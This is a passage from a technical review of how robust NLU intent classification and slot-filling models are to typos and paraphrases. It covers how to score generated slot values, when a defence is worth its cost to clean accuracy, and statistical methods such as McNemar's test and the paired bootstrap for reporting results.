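ChatGPT also scored far below trained models. In the same comparison, PSSAT scored 96.4 on clean text but only 68.3 on typos, and ChatGPT with altered utterances nearly matched that lower score. These results are for a 2023 model and are weak evidence about current ones.

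There seem to be few published tests of current prompted models on noisy slot filling. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) proposes a prompting strategy for perturbed questions, but frames the task as choosing among candidate answers. Other recent work uses audio instead of written requests. In *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2025), Hacioglu, Manjunath and Stolcke found that these speech models fell short of an estimated upper limit on robustness, and narrowed the gaps by changing the training data, architecture and training strategy. In *Slot Filling as a Reasoning Task for SpeechLLMs* (2025), the same team improved slot filling by training the model to reason in steps.

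Reasoning may help with typed errors too. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, letting models reason before answering recovered almost all the accuracy lost to typing errors, but none of the accuracy lost when questions were reworded as speech. Replacing words with similar-sounding ones hardly lowered accuracy even without reasoning. The questions were mostly arithmetic, code and multiple choice, where a model can often ignore a garbled word, but a slot filler has to handle that word.

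### Typos and zero-shot intents in 2026

Ganesh and colleagues tested the robustness of their 41 open-weight models on the first 500 requests in the MASSIVE test set. They added typos, converted the text to lower case, removed punctuation, and swapped neighbouring words, drawing the random changes only once. They focused on the 28 models that got more than 30% of the clean requests right.

Typos did by far the most damage. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but its reported drop was 11.7, compared with 1.3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy doesn't predict robustness to typos, and recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for requests likely to contain them.

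The paper calls these drops percentage points, but that can't be right. With 500 requests, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.2 points. The figures do fit relative drops: 42 of 359 correct answers lost is 11.7%, and 4 of 312 is 1.3%. The choice affects which model is ahead:

| Model | Clean accuracy | With typos, if drops are relative | With typos, if drops are in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8 | 63.4 | 60.1 |
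| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4 | 61.6 | 61.1 |

On the more likely reading, the "fragile" model is still slightly more accurate on requests with typos and much more accurate on clean ones. On either reading, the two models differ by less than 2 points on requests with typos, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. A small drop in accuracy is therefore a poor reason to choose a model. The results also come from a single random draw, and the model with the smallest drop of the 28 probably had some luck.

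Lowercasing did not change any model's accuracy, most likely because the requests were already in lower case. The result does not show how the models would handle capitals.

*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) uses "intent" in a different sense, to mean the kind of prompt a language model has received, such as mathematics, code or general text. Classifying the prompt lets a system route it to a suitable model. The training-free methods record statistics of the model's internal vectors as it processes the prompt, and pick the class with the most similar statistics. The trained methods fit a small classifier to such vectors.

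The trained classifiers and the training-free methods both did very well on easy distinctions, but the trained classifiers were usually better on hard ones, such as Java versus Python. The training-free methods tended to be more stable when a prompt mixed several intents or contained misleading wording. This may not carry over to assistant commands, since statistics averaged over a whole request could easily blur the difference between "cancel the alarm" and "pause the alarm".

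### Scoring slots that a model writes out

A tagger can only label words that are in the request. A generative model that writes out slot values can correct them, rephrase them or make them up, so its score depends much more on the matching rule. Suppose a user types "book a flight from San Jsoe to NYC", and the test labels copy the text as typed:

| Slots the model writes | Slot F1, exact string | Slot F1, intended city |
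|---|---|---|
| San Jsoe, NYC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| San Jose, NYC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| San Jose, New York City | 0 | 1.0 |
| San Juan, NYC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Exact string matching scores a corrected typo in a city name the same as a wrong city, and it gives the best score to the misspelled name, which a booking system might not recognise. Part of a language model's apparent drop in score on misspelled text could therefore come from helpful corrections. Dong and colleagues evaluated ChatGPT's answers by hand but do not say whether they counted corrected values as right.

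One remedy is to convert both values to a standard form before comparing them, for instance turning "five am" into 05:00. This works for times and cities, but song titles and people's names rarely have a complete list of accepted forms. Researchers who test function calling, where a language model supplies the arguments of a software command, have tried other rules:

- *CONFETTI* (2025) uses an automatic measure of agreement in meaning for text values, and marks all other values right or wrong. Such a measure accepts rewordings, but could give partial credit to the wrong city.
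- *T1-Bench* (2026) scores parameters with precision, recall and F1, and also runs the correct command to see whether the model's commands produced an identical result. "NYC" and "New York City" would both pass if they returned the same flights. So would a wrong date if neither search found any.

Evaluations also need a rule for scoring malformed answers. Ganesh and colleagues ignored capitalization, articles and punctuation, required an exact match otherwise, and counted invalid answers as wrong. One small reasoning model scored 0 on MASSIVE because it used up its limit of 20 output tokens before reaching an answer. Ganesh and colleagues don't report how many answers were invalid, so some of the drop in scores from typos may come from invalid labels rather than misunderstood requests.

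With newer models, invented values may be a bigger problem than formatting errors. *System 1 agents* (2026), which promotes a competing method, counted errors in function calls by five Gemma, Nemotron and Qwen models with reasoning turned on. No model broke the required format in more than 4 of its 1,061 to 1,751 calls, but about 5% to 18% of each model's calls contained a made-up value. In slot filling, a made-up value would be a false positive, and an assistant might act on a date or destination that the user never mentioned.

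## Comparing the cases and reporting the cost to clean accuracy

Some defences lower clean scores by several points, others leave them roughly unchanged, and a few raise them. Here are the main cases side by side. The gains are plain averages over each study's altered test sets, so they can differ slightly from the published averages. A negative clean cost means the clean score improved.

| Study | Model and defence | Altered test text | Metric | Clean cost | Robustness gain |
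|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einolghozati and colleagues | LSTM, augmentation | Machine paraphrases that changed the undefended model's intent | Exact match | 0.7 | 11.1 |
| Einolghozati and colleagues | LSTM, logit pairing + augmentation | The same | Exact match | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues | BERT, augmentation, ATIS | NATURE Random: one random operator per utterance | Exact match | 2.9 | 2.7 |
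| Cao and colleagues | LSTM, adversarial training, SNIPS | Random letter changes | Slot F1 | −4.0 | 6.2 |
| Cao and colleagues | BERT, adversarial training, SNIPS | Random letter changes | Slot F1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sengupta and colleagues | BERT, tuned mixture, ATIS | Seven kinds of noise, from annotators and programs | Intent accuracy | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| Sengupta and colleagues | BERT, tuned mixture, SNIPS | Six kinds of noise, from annotators and programs | Slot F1 | 1.2 | 15.8 (1.9 without capitals) |
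| Liu and colleagues | LSTM, random characters, Noise-SF | Five kinds of noise, from crowd workers | Slot F1 | −0.2 | 3.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | BERT, random characters, Noise-SF | The same | Slot F1 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | LSTM, random characters with logits loss, SNIPS | Six kinds of noise from a program | Slot F1 | 17.6 | −11.0 |
| Cooper Stickland and colleagues | XLM-R, augmentation + contrastive pre-training, ATIS | Wikipedia editors' corrected errors, several languages | Slot F1 | −12.6 | 18.4 |
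| Qiang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, consistency training | Sound-alikes, synonyms and paraphrases from programs | Slot F1 | Not reported | 69% of the relative drop |
| Li and colleagues | BERT, FreeLB++, news articles | Three search attacks | Accuracy | −0.6 | 26.5 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | BERT, word recogniser with neutral fallback, film reviews | One-letter search attack | Accuracy | 2.0 | 29.2 |
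| Jia and colleagues | Convolutional network, interval bounds, film reviews | Search attack with listed synonyms | Accuracy | 8 | 67.1 |

The last three rows concern whole-sentence classification. Search attacks push an undefended model's accuracy very low, so a defense can improve it by much more than on a fixed test set.

### Why the costs differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. When Cao and colleagues defended their attention-based LSTM on SNIPS, its clean score rose by 0.9 points in intent accuracy, 4.0 in slot F1 and 8.3 in exact match. Losses also grow from intent accuracy to slot F1 to exact match, as they did with augmentation in the NATURE experiment, so a loss of 1.2 points in slot F1 may be as serious as a loss of 3 points in exact match. This explanation needs no further test, since the figures for each metric come from the same model's output.

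The effect on the clean score also depends on the training loss. On SNIPS, Liu and colleagues found that the clean score fell by 0.2 points for character changes with the augmentation loss and by 17.6 points with the logits loss. On Noise-SF, the logits loss raised the clean score by 0.4 points. The reason for this difference is untested. The logits loss may have been weighted too heavily, but Liu and colleagues observed that it was usually much smaller than the ordinary loss during training. Repeating the SNIPS runs with several weights would show whether the weight is the cause.

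Weak baselines seem to explain most of the clean gains. Adversarial training helped the LSTM models far more than BERT, and XLM-R, which had often tagged foreign carrier words as slots, gained 12.6 points. However, Cao and colleagues also used a smaller perturbation for BERT and applied it at a different layer, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of baseline strength. Some models with low baseline scores also lost accuracy. Stack-Prop+BERT got only 67.8% of NLU-ED utterances completely right and still lost 1.6 points, and the weather and alarm LSTM lost 0.7. Training the same model on 10%, 30% and 100% of a dataset, with and without the defence, could test the explanation, but none of the slot-filling results above come from such an experiment.

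Wrong slot labels in the added data are another plausible cause of lower clean accuracy. On SNIPS, training on back-translated data lowered BERT's clean slot F1 by 2.7 points, while its intent accuracy rose slightly. Training on abbreviations, which are easier to label, lowered slot F1 by only 0.2 points. But back-translation also changes the text more than abbreviation does. Correcting the labels by hand and retraining would separate the two effects, but Sengupta and colleagues don't report doing this.

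The choice of altered test set affects the measured gain but not the loss of clean accuracy. On ATIS, the same augmented model gained about seven times as much on the Hard version of NATURE as on the Random version.

### The break-even share

Whether a given cost is worth paying depends on how often users send perturbed requests. Let p be the share of such requests, c the clean cost and g the robustness gain. A defence then changes overall accuracy by

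p × g − (1 − p) × c,

which is positive when

p > c / (c + g).

The right-hand side is the break-even share. For the weather and alarm assistant, augmentation with both languages breaks even when 0.7 / (0.7 + 11.1), or about 6%, of requests are perturbed. Pairing plus augmentation breaks even at 3.5 / (3.5 + 12.1), or about 22%.

These figures compare each defence with no defence. A team that already uses augmentation should compare the two defended models directly. Adding pairing costs another 2.8 points on clean requests and gains 1.0 on perturbed ones, so it pays only above 2.8 / 3.8, or about 74%. The table shows overall exact match accuracy at different shares:

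| Perturbed requests | Undefended | Augmentation | Pairing + augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.2 | 84.1 | 81.5 |
| 10% | 81.3 | 81.8 | 79.4 |
| 25% | 72.6 | 74.9 | 73.0 |
| 40% | 63.9 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| 80% | 40.8 | 49.5 | 49.8 |

At a 25% share, pairing plus augmentation performs better than no defence but worse than augmentation alone. A break-even share measured only against the undefended model would not show that augmentation alone performs better.

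The calculation assumes that perturbed requests in traffic resemble the altered test set, which is doubtful because Einolghozati and colleagues kept only paraphrases that changed the intent the undefended model predicted. Suppose that only one in five real paraphrases does this, and that the defence has the same effect on the other four as on clean text. Augmentation's average gain on paraphrases would then be 0.2 × 11.1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.7 points, and it would break even when about 30% of requests were paraphrases, instead of 6%. Pairing plus augmentation would lose an average of 0.4 points on paraphrases as well as losing accuracy on clean text, so it would never break even.

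The results also depend on the source of the paraphrases. On the autoencoder's sentences, which came from neither translator, augmentation gained 3.2 points, which gives a break-even share of 18%. Pairing plus augmentation gained nothing on these sentences.

The formula is only approximate for slot F1, because the F1 of mixed traffic is an average of the clean and perturbed F1 weighted by the number of true and predicted slots instead of the number of requests. The approximation is good if clean and perturbed requests contain similar numbers of slots. Using it, the tuned noise mixture on SNIPS breaks even when 7% of traffic is perturbed if a sixth of the perturbed requests are in capitals, and when 38% is perturbed if none are.

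When a defence helps with one kind of noise and hurts with another, each kind needs its own term:

change = Σ over kinds (share × gain) − clean share × clean cost.

On Noise-SF, training BERT on character changes raised F1 by 10.4 points on typos, but lowered it by 0.5 to 0.8 points on each kind of rewording and by 0.2 points on clean text. If paraphrased, wordy and simplified requests each made up 10% of typed traffic, this defence would raise overall F1 only if more than about 3% of requests contained typos. The average gain of 2.1 points gives a break-even share of about 9% for all perturbed requests combined, but this figure would mean little for traffic with a different mix of perturbations.

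These calculations weight all errors equally. If a wrong answer to a clean request does twice as much harm as one to a perturbed request, the loss in clean accuracy counts double, and augmentation's break-even share in the weather and alarm assistant rises from 6% to 11%.

### Dominance

No traffic figures are necessary when one defence dominates another, meaning that it scores at least as well on both clean and perturbed text and better on at least one. Among the ten weather and alarm models, only four are undominated. The ensemble of five undefended models dominates the single one. Augmentation with Spanish dominates Spanish pairing, with or without augmentation, and adding clean pairing to the other two methods lowers both scores. Each of the remaining four is best over some range:

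| Perturbed requests | Highest overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Below 15% | Ensemble of five undefended models |
| 15% to 25% | Augmentation (Spanish) |
| 25% to 74% | Augmentation (both languages) |
| Above 74% | Pairing + augmentation (both languages) |

Augmentation with both languages breaks even with a single undefended model at 6% and with the ensemble at about 17%, but the ensemble needs five times as much computation for each request. An ensemble of augmented models might beat all four, but Einolghozati and colleagues did not test one.

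A defense that dominates another on average may not dominate it for every kind of perturbation. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, FreeLB++ dominates RanMASK on news articles on the average of the three attacks, but RanMASK is almost 8 points more accurate under BERT-Attack.

Which defence dominates can also depend on the metric. On SNIPS, adding sub-word regularisation to the tuned mixture raised clean intent accuracy from 98.8% to 99.2% and left accuracy on altered text unchanged, so the combination dominates for intents. But the mixture alone is better at slot filling, with F1 scores of 95.8 on clean text and 94.5 on altered text, compared with 95.2 and about 93.5 for the combination. A team choosing by intent accuracy would therefore pick the defence that is worse at slot filling.

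Whether a defence appears to lower clean accuracy can depend on the metric. On clean ATIS data, adversarial training lowered BERT-large's slot F1 from 96.0 to 95.9 but raised its exact match from 88.2 to 88.8. This can happen when the defended model makes slightly more slot errors but concentrates them in fewer utterances, or when it corrects some intents. The differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

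Neither the relative drop nor the recovery rate can replace the scores, because either measure can also reverse a comparison. The relative drop did so for the two kinds of adversarial training, and the recovery rate did so for token cut and character changes.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the requests users might make, so another sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to measure this uncertainty for language models, and most of the method applies equally to slot filling. For a score s that is the share of n independent utterances a model gets right, the standard error and the 95% interval are

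standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

interval = s ± 1.96 × standard error.

| Score | Test set | Utterances | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 87.1 | Weather and alarm, clean | 7,000 | ±0.8 |
| Intent accuracy, 97.5 | ATIS, clean | 893 | ±1.0 |
| Exact match, 88.2 | ATIS, clean | 893 | ±2.1 |
| Accuracy under attack, 40 | News articles | 1,000 | ±3.0 |
| Intent accuracy, 91.4 | ATIS, paraphrases | 217 | ±3.7 |
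| Intent accuracy, 89.2 | ATIS, abbreviations | 99 | ±6.1 |

The formula is unreliable when a model makes few errors. On the 98 abbreviated SNIPS utterances, the interval for the tuned mixture's intent accuracy of 98.6% would extend above 100%. An exact binomial interval avoids this.

Altered copies of an utterance are not independent, since a request that is hard in one form is often hard in another. Noise-SF has 4,305 noisy utterances but only 861 original requests. If all five versions of a request always succeeded or failed together, the true standard error would be √5 (about 2.2) times the one calculated by treating the 4,305 utterances as independent. Miller reports a real mathematics test with 250 questions, each in several languages, where accounting for these groups raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language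 Models* (2026) handles this problem by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding that the standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

### Paired comparisons

The cost to clean accuracy is the difference between two scores on the same utterances, so it can be measured more precisely than either score alone. But if we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the 0.7-point cost of augmentation in the weather and alarm assistant, this gives an interval of ±1.1 points, so the true cost could be anywhere from −0.4 to 1.8 points. The break-even share could then be as high as 14%, even if the gain were known exactly.

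A paired comparison ignores the utterances on which both models are right or both are wrong. Let b be the number that only the defended model gets right and a the number that only the undefended model gets right. The clean cost is (a − b) / n, and its standard error is approximately

√(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n.

A loss of 0.7 points on 7,000 queries means 49 fewer queries labelled correctly. If the defence broke 149 queries and fixed 100, the standard error would be 0.23 points and the interval ±0.4, so the loss would be statistically significant. If it broke 549 and fixed 500, the interval would be ±0.9, and the loss could be due to chance. Einolghozati and colleagues don't report these counts. The 3.5-point loss with pairing is significant either way.

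McNemar's test uses the same counts. If the defence makes no difference, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either model. The probability that five disagreements all favour the same model is then 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%, and for six it is 3%. At the usual 5% level, a single pair of models must therefore differ by at least six utterances for the difference to be significant.

Most of the exact match results for BERT in the study by Cao and colleagues fail this rule. On SNIPS, the largest change for the three BERT models was 0.4 points, or three utterances out of 700. On ATIS, only DistilBERT's gain of about six utterances could pass, and only if the defended model also got right every utterance that the undefended one did.

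Pairing also determines how large a test set has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a clean cost of δ when the models disagree on a share d of utterances, one needs approximately

n = 7.8 × d / δ².

If the models disagree on 3% of utterances, detecting a 1-point drop in clean accuracy takes a test set of about 2,350 utterances. The ATIS test set has 893, enough to reliably detect only drops of about 1.6 points or more. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for paired and grouped comparisons, cites an earlier finding that many standard test sets in language processing are too small to detect the effects claimed in papers.

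### Intervals for F1

McNemar's test works for intent accuracy and exact match, where each utterance is right or wrong. Slot F1 needs another method because it depends on the total numbers of correct, predicted and true slots. The paired bootstrap is the usual choice:

1. For each utterance, record those three counts for both models.
2. Draw as many utterances as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Use the same draw for both models.
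3. Add up the counts, calculate both F1 scores and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Suppose a test set has three utterances, with these results:

| Utterance | True slots | Correct, undefended | Correct, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If each model predicts as many slots as the utterances contain, both have an F1 of 5/6, or 0.83. But a draw of A, B and B gives 0.50 for the undefended model and 1.00 for the defended one, while a draw of A, C and C gives 1.00 and 0.75. The difference between the models varies widely across draws because three utterances provide very little evidence. If the test set includes altered copies, each draw should take an original request together with all its copies. Calculating the break-even share in every draw also gives an interval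 for that share.

An alternative is a randomisation test, which repeatedly swaps the two models' outputs on about half of the utterances, chosen at random, and counts how often the difference in F1 is at least as large as the one observed. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* uses this test for precision and F-score, and finds that tests that treat the two sets of results as independent often understate the significance of a difference. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) also matches the test to the metric, using McNemar's test for right-or-wrong labels and the paired bootstrap for a parsing score whose distribution is unknown.

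Testing many defences at once produces false positives. Liu and colleagues compared 21 defended LSTM models with the undefended one on five kinds of noise. If none of the defences had any effect, about five of these 105 comparisons would appear significant at the 5% level. *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions* (2024) applies several corrections for this. The simplest, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The paper's p-value of 0.0014 for one pair of systems would become 0.15 if it were one of 105.

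### Variation between training runs

None of these intervals accounts for the randomness of training. Runs with different seeds (the starting values for the random number generator) produce different models, so a defence may appear to help because of a lucky run. Sengupta et al. and Liu et al. each averaged three runs, which reduces the problem, but they don't report how much the results varied between runs.

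Suppose the defended and undefended models' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between training runs. With three runs of each model, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of √(0.5² / 3 + 0.5² / 3), or about 0.4 points, counting only the variation between runs. Estimating the standard deviation from so few runs adds uncertainty, which widens the 95% interval to about ±1.1 points. That is larger than most of the drops in clean accuracy reported for BERT.

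One can average each utterance's score over the runs before comparing the models, and then add the variance between runs. A bootstrap that draws both runs and utterances at random does this in one step. Simply pooling the runs would wrongly treat three runs on 893 utterances as 2,679 independent tests.

Language models that sample their answers add another source of randomness, even without retraining. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this randomness from the variation between questions, and finds that paired comparisons with averaged answers can detect differences several times smaller. In an example by Miller with evenly spread question difficulty, averaging two answers per question reduces the variance of a score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce variance, because that changes the model's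 behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

### A reporting standard

A study of a slot-filling defence should report the following:

1. **Both scores for every metric.** Give clean and perturbed scores in intent accuracy, slot F1 and exact match, for the undefended and the defended model. Readers can then calculate any relative measure themselves.
2. **Each perturbation separately.** Give the size of each test set and say who or what altered the text. If there is an average, state the weights.
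3. **Matched clean controls.** Score both models on the clean versions of exactly those utterances that were altered, so that a hard subset doesn't look like damage from noise.
4. **Equal tuning and data.** Try as many settings for the undefended model as for the defended one, choose them on development data, and disclose any additional text. A baseline trained for the same number of steps shows how much of the gain comes from longer training.
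5. **Attacks on the defended model.** If the test uses a search attack, run it again on each defended model, with the same limits, and check the slot labels of the altered text.
6. **Intervals.** Give paired intervals for the clean cost and each gain, keep copies of the same utterance together, and show the results of individual runs.
7. **Computing cost.** Give the training time and the extra time or number of model runs per request.

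Publishing each model's predictions for every utterance would let others calculate most of these figures. If that isn't possible, a report can use Miller's suggested tables, which include the correlation between the two models' scores, so that readers can calculate a paired interval.

Sengupta and colleagues published enough results to fill in much of this for the tuned mixture on ATIS. The intervals below treat the models as independent because the paper gives no paired results. They cover only sampling error. The clean row averages the control sets, and its interval assumes 893 utterances.

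| Test set | Utterances | Intent accuracy | Change, with interval | Slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean controls | – | 97.9 → 97.5 | −0.4 ± 1.4 | 94.5 → 94.5 |
| Capitals | 893 | 72.2 → 98.3 | 26.1 ± 3.1 | 22.7 → 94.9 |
| Misspellings | 893 | 97.4 → 98.0 | 0.6 ± 1.4 | 86.5 → 95.0 |
| Punctuation | 243 | 98.9 → 99.2 | 0.3 ± 1.7 | 87.8 → 94.4 |
| Synonyms | 225 | 76.8 → 91.7 | 14.9 ± 6.6 | 91.0 → 90.5 |
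| Paraphrases | 217 | 77.8 → 91.4 | 13.6 ± 6.7 | 89.8 → 89.4 |
| Morphological variants | 115 | 97.4 → 97.1 | −0.3 ± 4.2 | 94.7 → 95.0 |
| Abbreviations | 99 | 85.5 → 89.2 | 3.7 ± 9.2 | 78.0 → 92.0 |

The remaining items are less complete:

| Item | Tuned mixture on ATIS |
|---|---|
| Exact match | Not reported |
| Matched controls | Used, but the defended model's scores appear only as an average |
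| Tuning | Default settings for both models; four or five noise rates tried for most kinds of noise, possibly on test data |
| Search attack | None |
| Training runs | Three, reported only as an average |
| Training time | 13 minutes undefended, 57 defended |
| Extra time per request | None, since the defence acts only during training |

For intents, the gains on capitals, synonyms and paraphrases are well outside sampling error, but the gain on abbreviations is about four utterances. The 0.4-point drop in clean accuracy could be zero or almost 2 points. If the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.8, a paired interval for the drop would run from −0.2 to 1.0 points. The slot results show no loss on clean text and small losses on synonyms and paraphrases, but they have no intervals because calculating them requires the predictions for each utterance.
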